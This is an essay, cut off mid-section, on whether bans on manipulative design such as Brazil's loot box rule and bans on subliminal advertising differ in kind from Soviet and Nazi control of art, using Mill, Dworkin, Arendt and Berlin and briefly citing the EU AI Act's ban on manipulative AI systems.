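# Protection from manipulative design and totalitarian control: whether they differ in kind, and where the line falls

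## The question and its terms

Governments in many countries restrict products and messages on the ground that they influence people without their reasoned agreement. Such rules have covered subliminal advertising, cigarettes, random prizes sold inside video games, and endless social media feeds. Supporters describe the rules as protection from manipulation. Critics answer that a state that decides what may influence its citizens is using a tool of totalitarian control. Totalitarian control here means rule by a power that claims authority over every part of life, including taste and belief, and permits no independent check or rival source of influence. Political philosophers have long asked whether protection and control differ in kind or only in degree, and new laws on digital products have given the question practical importance.

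One recent protective rule is Brazil's ban on loot boxes. It is part of a statute on children's online safety that President Lula signed in September 2025 over the opposition of some deputies and technology companies, according to JURIST's *Brazil passes new law to protect children's online privacy* (2025). The statute defines a loot box as a game feature that lets a player pay for random virtual items or advantages without knowing beforehand what they are or whether they will be useful (English translation from Brazil's Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, 2025). The ban covers games aimed at children or likely to reach them, though MediaLaws' *The ECA Digital, a game-changer for online gaming in Brazil* finds it unclear whether random prizes that players win for free also count. The statute took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on protection of children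 and adolescents in digital environments*. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to 50 million reais (about $9.4 million) or 10 percent of its Brazilian revenue.

In February 1948 the Soviet office that controlled concert repertoires banned a list of works by the composer Dmitri Shostakovich, including his Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Symphonies. The website shostakovich.ru reproduces an official note of 1949 that gives the reason as "formalistic tendencies". Formalism was the Soviet charge against art that seemed too concerned with its own technique to serve the public. The note also lists what orchestras could still play: the First, Fifth and Seventh Symphonies, the film music and the songs. Gresham College's *The Year 1948 in Soviet Music* (2022), by the musicologist Marina Frolova-Walker, recounts that the ban followed a resolution of 10 February condemning six composers.

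The two prohibitions have some uncomfortable similarities. Each binds a supplier and does not punish the audience. Each concerns something that makes no assertion, so nobody can defend it as an argument. In both countries, officials acted in the public's name. One Soviet note of 1949 described the Eighth and Ninth Symphonies as "condemned by the Soviet public". Brazil shields children, while the Soviet order governed adults. That difference matters, but it explains little of what separates the two prohibitions, since democracies also restrict what advertisers and cigarette makers may do to adults.

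### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Part of the answer may depend on how an influence works. Persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, as when a host mentions that the last train leaves at eleven and a guest decides to go home early. Coercion uses force or threats to make the alternatives unacceptable. Someone being mugged at knifepoint can technically refuse to hand over their money, but refusing is too dangerous to be a reasonable option. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that persuasion and coercion are nearly opposite in moral standing, but both are forthright in that the target usually knows what is going on.

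Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor the giving of reasons and that works on a person's decision by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) includes the case of a father who wants his grown child to visit, and who dwells on the years he spent raising the child and on how few he may have left. The definition has to mention judgment because plenty of harmless influence is neither coercion nor argument. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. The suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like day to day, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from harmless influence (the main proposals are concealment, trickery and pressure), and some doubt that any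 definition will cover every case.

Manipulative design means shaping a product, interface or message so that it manipulates the people who use it. Brazil's Ministry of Justice and Public Security explains the idea to the public with the example of someone who tries to close an account, meets one obstacle after another, and gives up. Deceptive interfaces are often called dark patterns. A related term, addictive design, refers to features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling, though critics dispute the label. The Brazilian statute covers addictive design in a separate article, which requires companies to choose default settings that prevent "compulsive use" by children.

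Governments also steer people, sometimes through nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented to influence choice without forbidding anything or greatly changing incentives, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake below. Susser and colleagues think the cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it works outside the diner's awareness and uses a bias in how people choose, while a nutrition label does neither. They add that a manipulative policy may still be justified if it does enough good. A state may therefore both restrict manipulation and practise it.

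### Paternalism and the harm principle

When a government restricts an influence for the sake of the people exposed to it, critics usually call the restriction paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes three conditions for paternalism. X acts paternalistically toward Y if the act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, if Y has not consented to it, and if X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong, because legislatures tend to have several reasons for what they do.

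The loot box ban fits these conditions a little awkwardly, since it limits the company and protects the child. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes. He distinguishes such a ban from rules against air pollution because the smoker, unlike someone who breathes dirty air, consents to the harm, "assuming the relevant information is available to him". A ban overrides that consent if it is sound. But if manipulation produced the consent, the ban begins to resemble a law against fraud, which protects one person from another, and the charge of paternalism is much weaker.

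A censor can also meet the three conditions. One who sincerely believed that the Eighth Symphony corrupted its listeners would have been practising what Dworkin calls moral paternalism, interference for the good of a person's character. A paternalist rule can therefore fall on either side of the line.

The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). According to Mill's harm principle, society may compel a person against his will only to stop him from harming someone else. Others may argue or plead with him for his own sake, but "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion. The principle applies to adults. Children, Mill wrote, "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury", and Brazil's ban is easy to reconcile with that view.

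More troublingly, Mill in the same passage also exempted what he called backward states of society, where he accepted despotism so long as it aimed at improvement and achieved it. Whoever decides which people count as children has a lot of power. Mill saw this danger in his own country. He objected to limiting the number of beer houses in order to reduce temptation, because this suited only a society that treated its labouring classes "as children or savages".

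Mill was less sure about people who make their living from the weaknesses of others. He thought the law must tolerate gambling, but asked whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling-house. The argument against allowing it was that nothing is lost if people make their choices, wise or foolish, away from those "who stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own". Mill found considerable force in this argument, but would not decide whether it could justify punishing the keeper while the gambler went free. The seller of loot boxes is in roughly the same position as the gambling-house keeper.

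Paternalist rules also differ in how much they override. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also permits overriding informed, voluntary choices. The standard illustration is Mill's man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. Dworkin adds that if the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

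Mill held that when harm is possible but not certain, a person may only be warned, unless they are a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A defender of limits on endless feeds could argue that the feeds put users in such a state of absorption. A critic would reply that "absorption" applies equally well to someone deep in a novel.

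Soft and hard paternalism differ over the condition of the person choosing, while what Dworkin calls weak and strong paternalism differ over whether a rule corrects people's means or replaces their ends. In his examples, a seat belt law helps a driver who prefers safety to convenience but neglects to buckle up, because it gets him something he already wants. A motorcyclist who prefers the wind in her hair to safety has made no such mistake, so a helmet law replaces her priorities with someone else's. A Muscovite who wanted to hear the Eighth Symphony in 1948 was not mistaken about how to do it, so the ban went against an end. Loot boxes are harder to classify. A teenager who wants one particular sword and spends a month's pocket money on random boxes without getting it has probably misjudged the means, but one who enjoys the gamble for its own sake has not.

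### What a difference in kind would be

Two things differ in degree when one has more of something both have, and in kind when one has a feature the other lacks. Mill, for example, wrote that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain is "a measure differing only in degree" from prohibition, and is justifiable only if prohibition would be. People who say that protection and totalitarian control differ in kind could be referring to the act, its aim, or the structure of power behind the act and its aim.

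Mill thought censorship was wrong in itself. He argued that neither a tyrant nor a whole people with its elected government may silence an opinion: "The best government has no more title to it than the worst." On this view, forbidding a sales method and suppressing expression are different kinds of act, and no amount of popular support makes suppression acceptable. The symphony is a difficult case for this view. The Soviet complaint was about its form, the way the music was put together, so a censor can also claim to be regulating design and leaving opinions alone.

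Protection from manipulative design and totalitarian control seem to differ in aim. The Brazilian statute lists among its foundations respect for the individual's autonomy, protection against commercial exploitation, and education in critical thinking, while a totalitarian government wants to decide what its people like and believe. But a government can easily state an aim it doesn't hold, and it can pursue a good aim and a bad one with the same rule.

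The end of the Soviet ban best illustrates the structure of power, at least as the composer's widow, Irina Shostakovich, tells it on shostakovich.ru. Stalin telephoned to insist that Shostakovich join a delegation to the United States. Shostakovich asked how he could go when his music was banned at home. "By whom?" asked Stalin. The next day the repertoire committee received a reprimand, and orchestras could play the works again. If the story is accurate, lifting the ban was as arbitrary as imposing it, and nobody had voted on either or argued a case. Republican political philosophers use the term non-domination to mean not being subject to a power that can interfere at will and without being held to account. Brazil's ban, unlike the Soviet one, went through a congress in which some members opposed it. It would be odd if the structure of power were the whole difference, because the same restriction,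 word for word, could then be protection in one country and domination in another.

Protection and control can differ in kind even if nobody can say where one stops and the other starts, though critics sometimes argue otherwise. Nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, yet noon and midnight still differ. Sunstein treats manipulation the same way. He considers subliminal advertising a clear case and a warning about deer on a remote road clearly not one, with a vivid pitch for a particular mortgage somewhere in between. According to Noggle, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that there is any sharp boundary along this range.

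The comparison with dusk does not, however, show that protection and totalitarian control differ in kind. Hot and cold also have clear extremes and an unclear middle, yet they differ only in degree, so a blurred border is compatible with a difference in kind or in degree. Nor does the comparison show that a government that starts with protection will stop short of totalitarian control, which is a claim about politics and needs its own evidence.

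Six questions can be put to any particular restriction, and the cases that follow bear on them.

1. Whom does the rule bind? It might be a company, an artist, the audience, or the government itself.
2. What does it restrict? A rule can reach an idea, a whole work, a way of selling, a single feature of a product, or the hours of its use.
3. Whose idea of the good does it serve? The people under its protection may share the goal, or officials may have chosen it for them.
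4. Can people refuse it? Some protections come with an off switch or leave another supplier open, and some do not.
5. Can people contest it and secure its repeal? Courts, newspapers and elections are the usual routes, and in some countries none of them is open.
6. What does its enforcement require? In 1948, by Irina Shostakovich's account, couriers carried the list of banned works to every musician, who had to sign for it. Under the Brazilian statute, app stores and operating systems must ascertain the age or age range of their users, with limits on the sharing of children's data, and to find the children they have to check the adults as well.

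## State control of art in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

The Soviet order banning Shostakovich's symphonies was part of a system for controlling art that the Communist Party had been building since 1932. Nazi Germany began building its own in 1933. These are among the clearest cases of a state deciding which aesthetic influences may reach its citizens, and officials in both countries described this control as protection.

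### Germany: the artist and then the work

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, founded the Reich Chamber of Culture in September 1933, with separate chambers under it for fields such as literature, music, film and the visual arts. Anyone who wanted to work in one of these fields had to join. The visual arts chamber covered professions ranging from painting and architecture to horticulture and print dealing, according to an official manual translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Extracts from the Manual of the Reich Chamber of Culture* (1937). The literature chamber covered booksellers as well as authors, and its tasks included keeping the book market "free from un-German books".

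The chambers vetted people before judging their work, so a painter or architect could lose their living even if no official had objected to anything they had made. Members of the new Nazi associations had to be politically reliable and able to prove "Aryan" ancestry, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Degenerate" Art*. The film chamber could refuse anyone who lacked "the requisite reliability", wording that filmportal.de's *The Reich Chamber of Film* describes as intentionally vague. When the regime made membership compulsory for architects, the order in effect expelled Jews from the profession because the chamber did not admit them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Reich Edict Bars Jewish Architects*.

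Officials took much longer to settle which works were bad. Goebbels had admired the German Expressionists and hoped that a "Nordic Expressionism" might become the official style, while Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologue, led a more conservative faction. Hitler liked realistic and classical art, and Goebbels eventually adopted his taste. Even then nobody could be sure of the standard. In June 1937 Hitler inspected the works that loyal followers had picked for a grand exhibition of approved German art. Lumen Learning's *House of Art* recounts that Goebbels noted in his diary that Hitler was "wild with rage". Hitler had many of the works taken out.

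Goebbels reacted by planning a second exhibition, of art the public was meant to despise. On 30 June he authorised Adolf Ziegler, a painter who headed the visual arts chamber, to select and confiscate works from public collections, according to the V&A. Ziegler had also led the selection that enraged Hitler. His commission covered German art made since 1910, but the confiscations soon extended to foreign artists such as Piet Mondrian. Museum directors and curators who resisted the new policy lost their jobs, the Philadelphia Museum of Art notes. A law legalising the sale of the confiscated art came only a year later.

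"Degenerate Art" opened in Munich on 19 July 1937 with more than 600 works. The organisers hung paintings from the ceiling, left many unframed, labelled some wrongly, and painted slogans such as "crazy at any price" on the walls. They set the art beside photographs of physically disabled people to suggest that it was diseased, according to German History in Documents and Images. They barred minors because they said the art was harmful and corrupting. Ziegler complained about what museums had bought with "the hard-earned savings of the German people", as quoted in The Art Story's *Degenerate Art*. Over two million people came in 1937, while fewer than 500,000 visited the approved exhibition around the corner. Attendance figures don't show what visitors thought, since some came to jeer and others perhaps to see the pictures for the last time.

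The regime seized more than 20,000 works. It sold valuable ones abroad, including paintings by Matisse, Picasso and Van Gogh, and spent part of the money on armaments. In 1939, in the yard of Berlin's main fire station, it burned more than 5,000 works that it could not profit from. Loyalty to the regime did little to protect artists. The commission took Emil Nolde's work even though he was a member of the Nazi Party, as EBSCO notes. In 1941 the visual arts chamber expelled him and forbade him to work as a painter.

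### The Soviet Union: a method and its enforcement

In April 1932 the Communist Party ordered all competing literary associations to dissolve and replaced them with a single Soviet Writers' Union, according to EBSCO's *Socialist Realism Is Mandated in Soviet Literature*. Spartacus Educational's *Union of Soviet Writers* reports that writers who stayed outside found it almost impossible to publish. This arrangement resembled the German chambers, but the Soviet party also announced a positive doctrine, socialist realism, at the union's first congress in August 1934.

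Andrei Zhdanov, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, explained socialist realism to the delegates. Writers were to depict reality "in its revolutionary development" and to combine truthfulness with the ideological education of working people (Zhdanov, *Soviet Literature*, 1934). Stalin had called writers "engineers of human souls", and Zhdanov urged them to "remold the mentality of people in the spirit of socialism". Another speaker assured the delegates that socialist realism was only a guiding line and that everything else was open to "free, creative competition" (Marxists Internet Archive, *Soviet Writers Congress 1934*, 1934).

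The official Soviet line on art changed with party policy, though officials presented each version as permanent, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Socialist Realism*. Even Aleksandr Fadeev, who chaired the Writers' Union, had to rewrite a novel to keep up.

The doctrine that art should depict reality was hard to apply to instrumental music, and the first major musical case concerned an opera, Shostakovich's *Lady Macbeth of the Mtsensk District*. Critics had praised it, and it was succeeding abroad. Stalin reportedly walked out of a performance. Soon afterwards, on 28 January 1936, the party newspaper *Pravda* published an unsigned article, *Chaos Instead of Music*. It complained of dissonance, vulgarity and noise, suggested that the opera pleased foreigners because it "tickles the perverted taste of the bourgeois", and warned that the composer's game "may end very badly".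 Twelve years later the party acknowledged that *Pravda* had been writing on the Central Committee's instructions.

Theatres stopped staging the opera. Shostakovich continued writing his Fourth Symphony, which had many of the qualities that the *Pravda* article had attacked, but withdrew it a few days before its planned premiere in December 1936. Boosey & Hawkes' *Symphony No. 4 in C minor, op. 43 (Full Score)* describes this as a narrow escape from an official ban. Audiences first heard the symphony in 1961. In the same article, *Pravda* had used the name of the theatre director Vsevolod Meyerhold as a term of abuse. The secret police shot him in 1940.

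The events of 1948, which Frolova-Walker describes in a Gresham College lecture, followed a similar course but more formally. On 5 January Stalin attended *The Great Friendship*, an opera by Vano Muradeli, and called the music cacophony. The score was innocuous, but the opera's hero was plainly modelled on Sergo Ordzhonikidze, an old comrade who had quarrelled with Stalin over the purges and had probably shot himself. Stalin did not want anyone to reopen the matter. From 10 to 13 January the Central Committee summoned composers to a meeting, where Muradeli accepted his guilt and blamed more famous colleagues for leading him astray. On 10 February the party published its decree.

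The Central Committee's *Against Formalistic Tendencies in Soviet Music* (1948) accused six composers by name, "and others", of writing music "alien to the Soviet people and their artistic tastes". It did not analyse any recent work by the six. One of them, Gavriil Popov, seems to have replaced Dmitry Kabalevsky on the list. Officials spared Kabalevsky at the last moment, probably because of his connections.

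The repertoire ban came next, and concert managers went well beyond it, dropping almost everything the accused composers had written. Shostakovich lost his teaching post in Leningrad in July and his post in Moscow in August, according to shostakovich.ru. The Stalin Prize committee, afraid of choosing wrongly, judged every new symphony too risky and gave no award for one. For chamber music, it settled on a bland string quartet that was several years old and ineligible under the committee's own rules.

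The accused then had to show that they had reformed. Shostakovich and Prokofiev wrote statements of repentance, but Nikolai Myaskovsky, who was old and ill, refused. Shostakovich wrote a cantata praising Stalin's tree-planting programme and won a first-class Stalin Prize for it. He withheld the works he cared about until after Stalin's death. The party formally revoked the decree ten years after issuing it.

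### The language of protection

Both governments claimed to be protecting ordinary people from a harmful influence imposed by a small group. The Nazis borrowed the word "degenerate" from talk of crime, immorality and disability. The Central Committee complained of "neuropathological combinations" of sounds and accused composers of believing that the people were too immature to understand their music. Ziegler spoke of the public's savings as a consumer advocate might speak of money lost to a swindle. The Nazi government also campaigned against smoking, so it sometimes shared goals with democratic health ministries.

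People who want to restrict loot boxes argue that suppliers profit from an influence that harms those exposed to it, and that those people would not want if they understood it. Ziegler's complaint was roughly similar, which is why the comparison with consumer protection arises. The popular taste that Soviet officials invoked was also at least partly real. Frolova-Walker lists traditional composers' sincere dislike of modernism as one cause of the 1948 campaign, and thinks that many Soviet listeners did come to feel that accessible classical music belonged to them.

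But both regimes wanted more of art's power to influence people without giving them reasons. *Pravda* complained that Shostakovich had sacrificed "the power of good music to infect the masses". The German manual of 1937 assigned film a part in "the creation of a national will", and contained a boast about the sale of two and a half million cheap radio sets. A rule against manipulation restricts a way of influencing people, and should in principle bind the government that makes it. The Nazi and Soviet rules reserved that kind of influence for the state. Democracies often exempt their own campaigns from rules against manipulation, but their citizens can complain about the inconsistency in public.

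### The Weimar law against "trash and filth"

Before the Nazis took power, democratic Germany had a law to protect young people from bad reading, and historians have asked whether it prepared the way for Nazi censorship. Article 118 of the 1919 constitution promised no censorship but permitted laws against "trashy and obscene literature". "Trash" (*Schund*) mostly meant cheap serial adventures about heroes such as Buffalo Bill and the detective Nick Carter. "Filth" (*Schmutz*) meant sexual material that was not already illegal, and campaigners also applied the word to gay and lesbian magazines.

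Some of the campaigners' arguments resemble those now made against manipulative design. Holzhauser, in *Liberalismus und Zensur*, describes how critics likened reading trash to a drug habit that let young people escape their social reality. Ritzheimer (2016), in *"Trash," Censorship, and National Identity in Early Twentieth-Century Germany*, finds that newspapers often blamed a young offender's crimes on an addiction to such stories. She argues that campaigners had a strategic reason to focus on youth, because it let them present censorship as welfare and avoid directly opposing free speech.

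The *Gesetz zur Bewahrung der Jugend vor Schund- und Schmutzschriften* (1926) created a national list of restricted publications. Only state governments and youth offices could propose a title. A board then voted on it, made up of an official as chair and eight experts, two each from the arts, the book trade, youth welfare and education. Listing required six of the nine votes. The author or publisher could appeal to a higher board in Leipzig, which needed five of its seven votes to reject the appeal. Shops could not display or advertise a listed work, or sell it to anyone under 18. The boards could not list a work for its political, social, religious or ethical tendency as such.

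Adults could still buy a listed book if they asked for it. Theodor Heuss, a liberal deputy who supported the law and later became West Germany's first president, remarked in private that anyone who wanted to remain a pig was free to do so. His party split over the bill, with 15 of its deputies against and 12 in favour, according to Schulz's *Die Auseinandersetzungen um das erste Jugendmedienschutzgesetz in Deutschland 1926*. The law's weakest point was that it didn't define trash, because parliament had failed to agree on a definition. Heuss was content to rely on the examiners' feeling for literature, but opponents expected them to start judging books on political grounds. Bertolt Brecht wrote, "They say Buffalo Bill but mean the truth," as quoted in the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *When literature offends*.

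In practice, the law disappointed many of its supporters. Schulz finds that the compromises needed to pass it left the boards little room to act, and that the Munich board never justified liberals' fears. Outside the boards, however, public librarians in particular soon used the protection of youth as a pretext for removing politically unwelcome books, according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek.

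Historians disagree about the law's part in what came later. A 1983 exhibition in Berlin linked it directly to the Nazi bans. According to Holzhauser, the historian Detlev Peukert argued more cautiously in the exhibition's companion volume that the cultural conservatism of the 1920s helped create the social ties and habits of mind behind the book burnings, but did not lead straight to them. Stieg (1990), in *The 1926 German Law to Protect Youth against Trash and Dirt*, credits the law with a "small but definite contribution" to the political alignments that made the Nazi takeover possible. Ritzheimer argues that local enforcement made censorship familiar and respectable, and that the Nazis then turned the word "trash" against Marxist, pacifist and Jewish writers.

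Maase (2002), however, argues in *'Schundliteratur' und Jugendschutz im Ersten Weltkrieg* that the campaign against trash literature was more an attempt to educate popular taste than a form of literary censorship. During the First World War, campaigners even attacked patriotic war stories for being badly written and sensational, although the state welcomed their message. This was paternalistic, and rather snobbish, but it differs from suppressing opponents.

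What the Nazis did with the law supports Peukert's caution. They kept its vocabulary and at least some of the staff. Stieg notes that Heinz Dähnhardt, who had sat on the Berlin board, became the education ministry's official for public libraries. But the law was of little use to them. By 1935 the literature chamber's guidelines had replaced it, eliminating the expert panels, the six votes and the rule against political listing. Today Germany, now a democracy, again has a board that restricts works harmful to the young. A vague standard such as "trash" is always dangerous, but the degree of danger depends a good deal on who applies it and whether anyone can overrule them.

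### Three accounts of totalitarian rule

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the best-known checklist for totalitarianism in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). It has six features: an official ideology covering all of life; a single mass party, usually under one leader; a system of terror; a near-complete monopoly of mass communication; a similar monopoly of weapons; and central direction of the economy. The features had to occur together and support one another. They warned against calling a ruler totalitarian on the basis of a single feature, such as a secret police.

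The list as a whole marks a threshold, but each item on it is a matter of degree, as the phrase "near-complete" shows. Every modern state, for example, comes close to a monopoly of heavy weapons. On this account, no single restriction on a book or a product can be totalitarian by itself, because the word describes a regime. This usefully corrects loose uses of the word, but it gives little help in judging whether a new rule moves a country closer to the threshold.

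Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian rule differed in essence from tyranny. A tyrant destroys political life but may leave people alone at home, whereas a totalitarian movement also destroys private life and every kind of independent activity. In her account, the movement claims through its ideology to know the law by which history or nature moves, and it uses terror to remove people who stand in the way. People who play chess for its own sake have something in common that did not come from the party. Arendt quoted a Soviet demand to end "the neutrality of chess", whose author also rejected art for art's sake.

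Arendt's account fits the treatment of music better than the checklist does, since a wordless symphony can offer opposition only by being independent. It also explains why privacy mattered so much. In the summer of 1948 Shostakovich played his friend Isaak Glikman a satire on the anti-formalist campaign in great secrecy because, as Glikman recalled on shostakovich.ru, it was extremely dangerous. By Arendt's standard, the Weimar law fell far short of the line. The line may be less clear than she thought, because regimes acquire control over private life gradually, and Arendt herself did not think Nazi Germany became fully totalitarian at once.

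Isaiah Berlin examined how rulers justify such control to themselves. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he distinguished negative liberty, the area in which others do not interfere with a person, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Berlin thought positive liberty, though an attractive ideal, could be turned in stages into a justification for coercion. If people should master themselves, the reasoning goes, each must have a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Someone wiser may know better than they do what their higher selves want. The higher self may then be identified with something larger, such as a class, a nation or a party. A ruler who accepts this reasoning can ignore what people say they want and coerce them in the name of their "real" selves.

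Berlin accepted that coercing people for a good they cannot see may occasionally benefit them. His phrase "monstrous impersonation" refers to the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because their truer self has chosen it. The line between these two claims can be applied to a single rule. A government that tells smokers it is overriding their choice for the sake of their health has not crossed it. The Central Committee crossed it when it spoke for the Soviet people's tastes, because a Soviet listener who loved the Eighth Symphony then no longer counted as one of the people.

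The approach to that threshold is gradual, however. Many smokers say they want to quit, and it seems fair to take them at their word about which desire is really theirs. The philosopher Charles Taylor pressed this point against Berlin in 1979, arguing that people can be mistaken about their own deepest purposes, but that this does not put any official in a position to correct them. If Taylor is right, a defender of consumer protection may appeal to what people want on reflection, provided the evidence comes from the people themselves.

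### Objections to the category

Many historians distrust the word "totalitarian". It came into wide use during the Cold War, when it conveniently grouped a defeated enemy, Nazi Germany, with a current one, the Soviet Union. It can hide large differences between a regime built on racial extermination and one that claimed to be liberating workers. It also fits the Soviet Union badly after 1953, when mass terror receded but the party kept its monopoly on power. From the 1970s, social historians such as Sheila Fitzpatrick objected that the model treated Soviet society as passive under state control.

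Much in the history of art policy supports these critics. Mikkonen, a historian of Soviet music, finds that composers managed to protect their own interests after 1936, and that the Composers' Union had almost no victims in the terror of 1936 to 1938, while the Writers' Union suffered heavily. Frolova-Walker traces the 1948 campaign partly to overlooked composers who wanted a share of the money and recognition. She blames the union's new head, Tikhon Khrennikov, more than senior party officials for the restrictions that lingered after 1949. In Germany, rival leaders fought over what good art was, and the organisers of the "Degenerate Art" exhibition put it together in less than three weeks. Other writers instead broadened the term "totalitarian", among them Herbert Marcuse, who applied it to consumer societies.

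These objections are strong if "totalitarian" describes how people lived, since no government has controlled everything. They are weaker if the word describes the authority a government claims and the checks it refuses, because a government can claim authority over all of life and still exercise it incompetently. Stalin's officials publicly disgraced one composer instead of another who had better connections, and neither man could have appealed to a court.

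## Subliminal advertising and loot boxes: what makes an influence manipulative

Democracies also restrict influences that assert nothing, but they tend to forbid the technique rather than the message. Subliminal advertising and loot boxes are useful examples because they are nearly opposites. Subliminal advertising is hidden and barely works, while loot boxes are displayed openly in a game's shop and players spend a great deal of money on them.

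### The Vicary affair

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, called a press conference in New York and said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during showings of the film *Picnic* over six weeks that summer. The messages appeared every five seconds, too briefly to read. Each flash lasted three milliseconds according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, but a third of a millisecond according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent, according to Marsha Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*.

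Vicary thought Americans would be pleased to have invisible flashes in place of annoying commercials, according to a BBC piece reprinted in the trade magazine B&T. They were alarmed instead. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1957 best-seller, had already accused advertisers of exploiting people's hidden weaknesses. In January 1958, Vicary demonstrated the technique to members of Congress, officials and reporters, according to First Things' *Eat Popcorn*. The audience saw no flashes, as he had promised, and one senator reportedly said he wanted a hot dog.

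Vicary never explained how he had controlled the experiment. In 1962 he told the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, and many later writers doubt that he ran the experiment at all. Britain's Institute of Practitioners in Advertising had already forbidden its members to use the technique in 1958. The Television Act 1964 extended the prohibition to everything on commercial television, covering very brief images and any other device that influenced an audience "without their being aware, or fully aware" of it. The European Community banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989.

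### What experiments found

In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed a subliminal message 352 times during a Sunday evening programme, telling viewers to telephone, as Anthony Pratkanis recounts in *The Cargo-Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (1992). Telephone use did not rise. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in and none got it right. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard the claim that subliminal messages increased popcorn sales.

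Greenwald and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved memory or self-esteem. Some tapes carried the wrong label. After a month, neither kind had produced its advertised effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal messages and what people chose, which accounts for well under 1 percent of the variation in choices.

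The best-known positive result comes from Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*. They asked 61 Dutch students to watch a screen of capital letters for an occasional lowercase one. Meanwhile, the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, or a meaningless string of the same letters 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. The hidden brand name made thirsty students more likely to choose Lipton Ice but had little effect on the rest. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the 105 students a very salty sweet to make them thirsty, and again the flashes influenced mainly the thirsty students.

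These conditions favour the technique much more than a cinema's do. The students were staring at the right part of a screen, the flashes lasted about 70 times as long as the shortest estimate for Vicary's, and the choice came straight afterwards. In later experiments by the same group, led by Verwijmeren, the effect appeared only when people did not already drink the advertised brand by habit (*The Workings and Limits of Subliminal Advertising*, 2011), and a warning weakened it (*Warning: You Are Being Primed!*, 2013). Many priming effects from this period have failed in larger replications by independent teams, so results from samples of 61 and 105 call for some caution. At most, a subliminal message seems able to sway a thirsty person's choice between drinks.

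### Banning a technique that barely works

After a television commercial for a children's game flashed the words "Get it" before Christmas 1973, the US Federal Communications Commission declared the technique contrary to the public interest. It added, "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." On this view the attempt is wrong in itself, just as an attempted swindle is wrong even if it fools nobody. A critic can reply that nobody would bother to ban a technique that had no chance of working, such as advertising by telepathy.

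A better defence of the ban is that it deprives people of almost nothing. Advertisers can still show the same words on the screen long enough to read, and viewers lose nothing they wanted. The rule also applies whatever the message is and whoever sends it, including a government, whereas the Soviet repertoire committee picked out particular symphonies. This defence works for subliminal advertising but not for loot boxes, which some players enjoy and many developers rely on for income.

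Even a ban that sacrifices little can have problems. Regulators have treated the British rule as one about flashed images, but read literally it would forbid a good deal of film music, because few viewers are "fully aware" of how the violins in a sad scene affect them. A ban may also falsely reassure people, since the advertisements most likely to influence them are the ones they can see.

European rules for broadcasters and video services forbid subliminal techniques in advertising, whether or not anyone is harmed. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets conditions on its ban on AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.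 It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

An AI system that merely sold more popcorn would presumably not violate Article 5. The Act's preamble adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Article 5's harm threshold protects ordinary salesmanship, but it also requires regulators to show that a technique caused harm or was likely to, and the evidence on loot boxes is weakest on this point. The article also binds public authorities, though the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

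### How a loot box works

A player usually begins by exchanging real money for the game's own currency, such as gems, which makes prices harder to keep track of. The player spends the gems on a box. The software then picks an item at random, using probabilities set by the developer, and the most desirable items are usually the rarest. An animation draws out the suspense for a second or two. Most of the time the player gets an item they did not particularly want, and the game offers another box.

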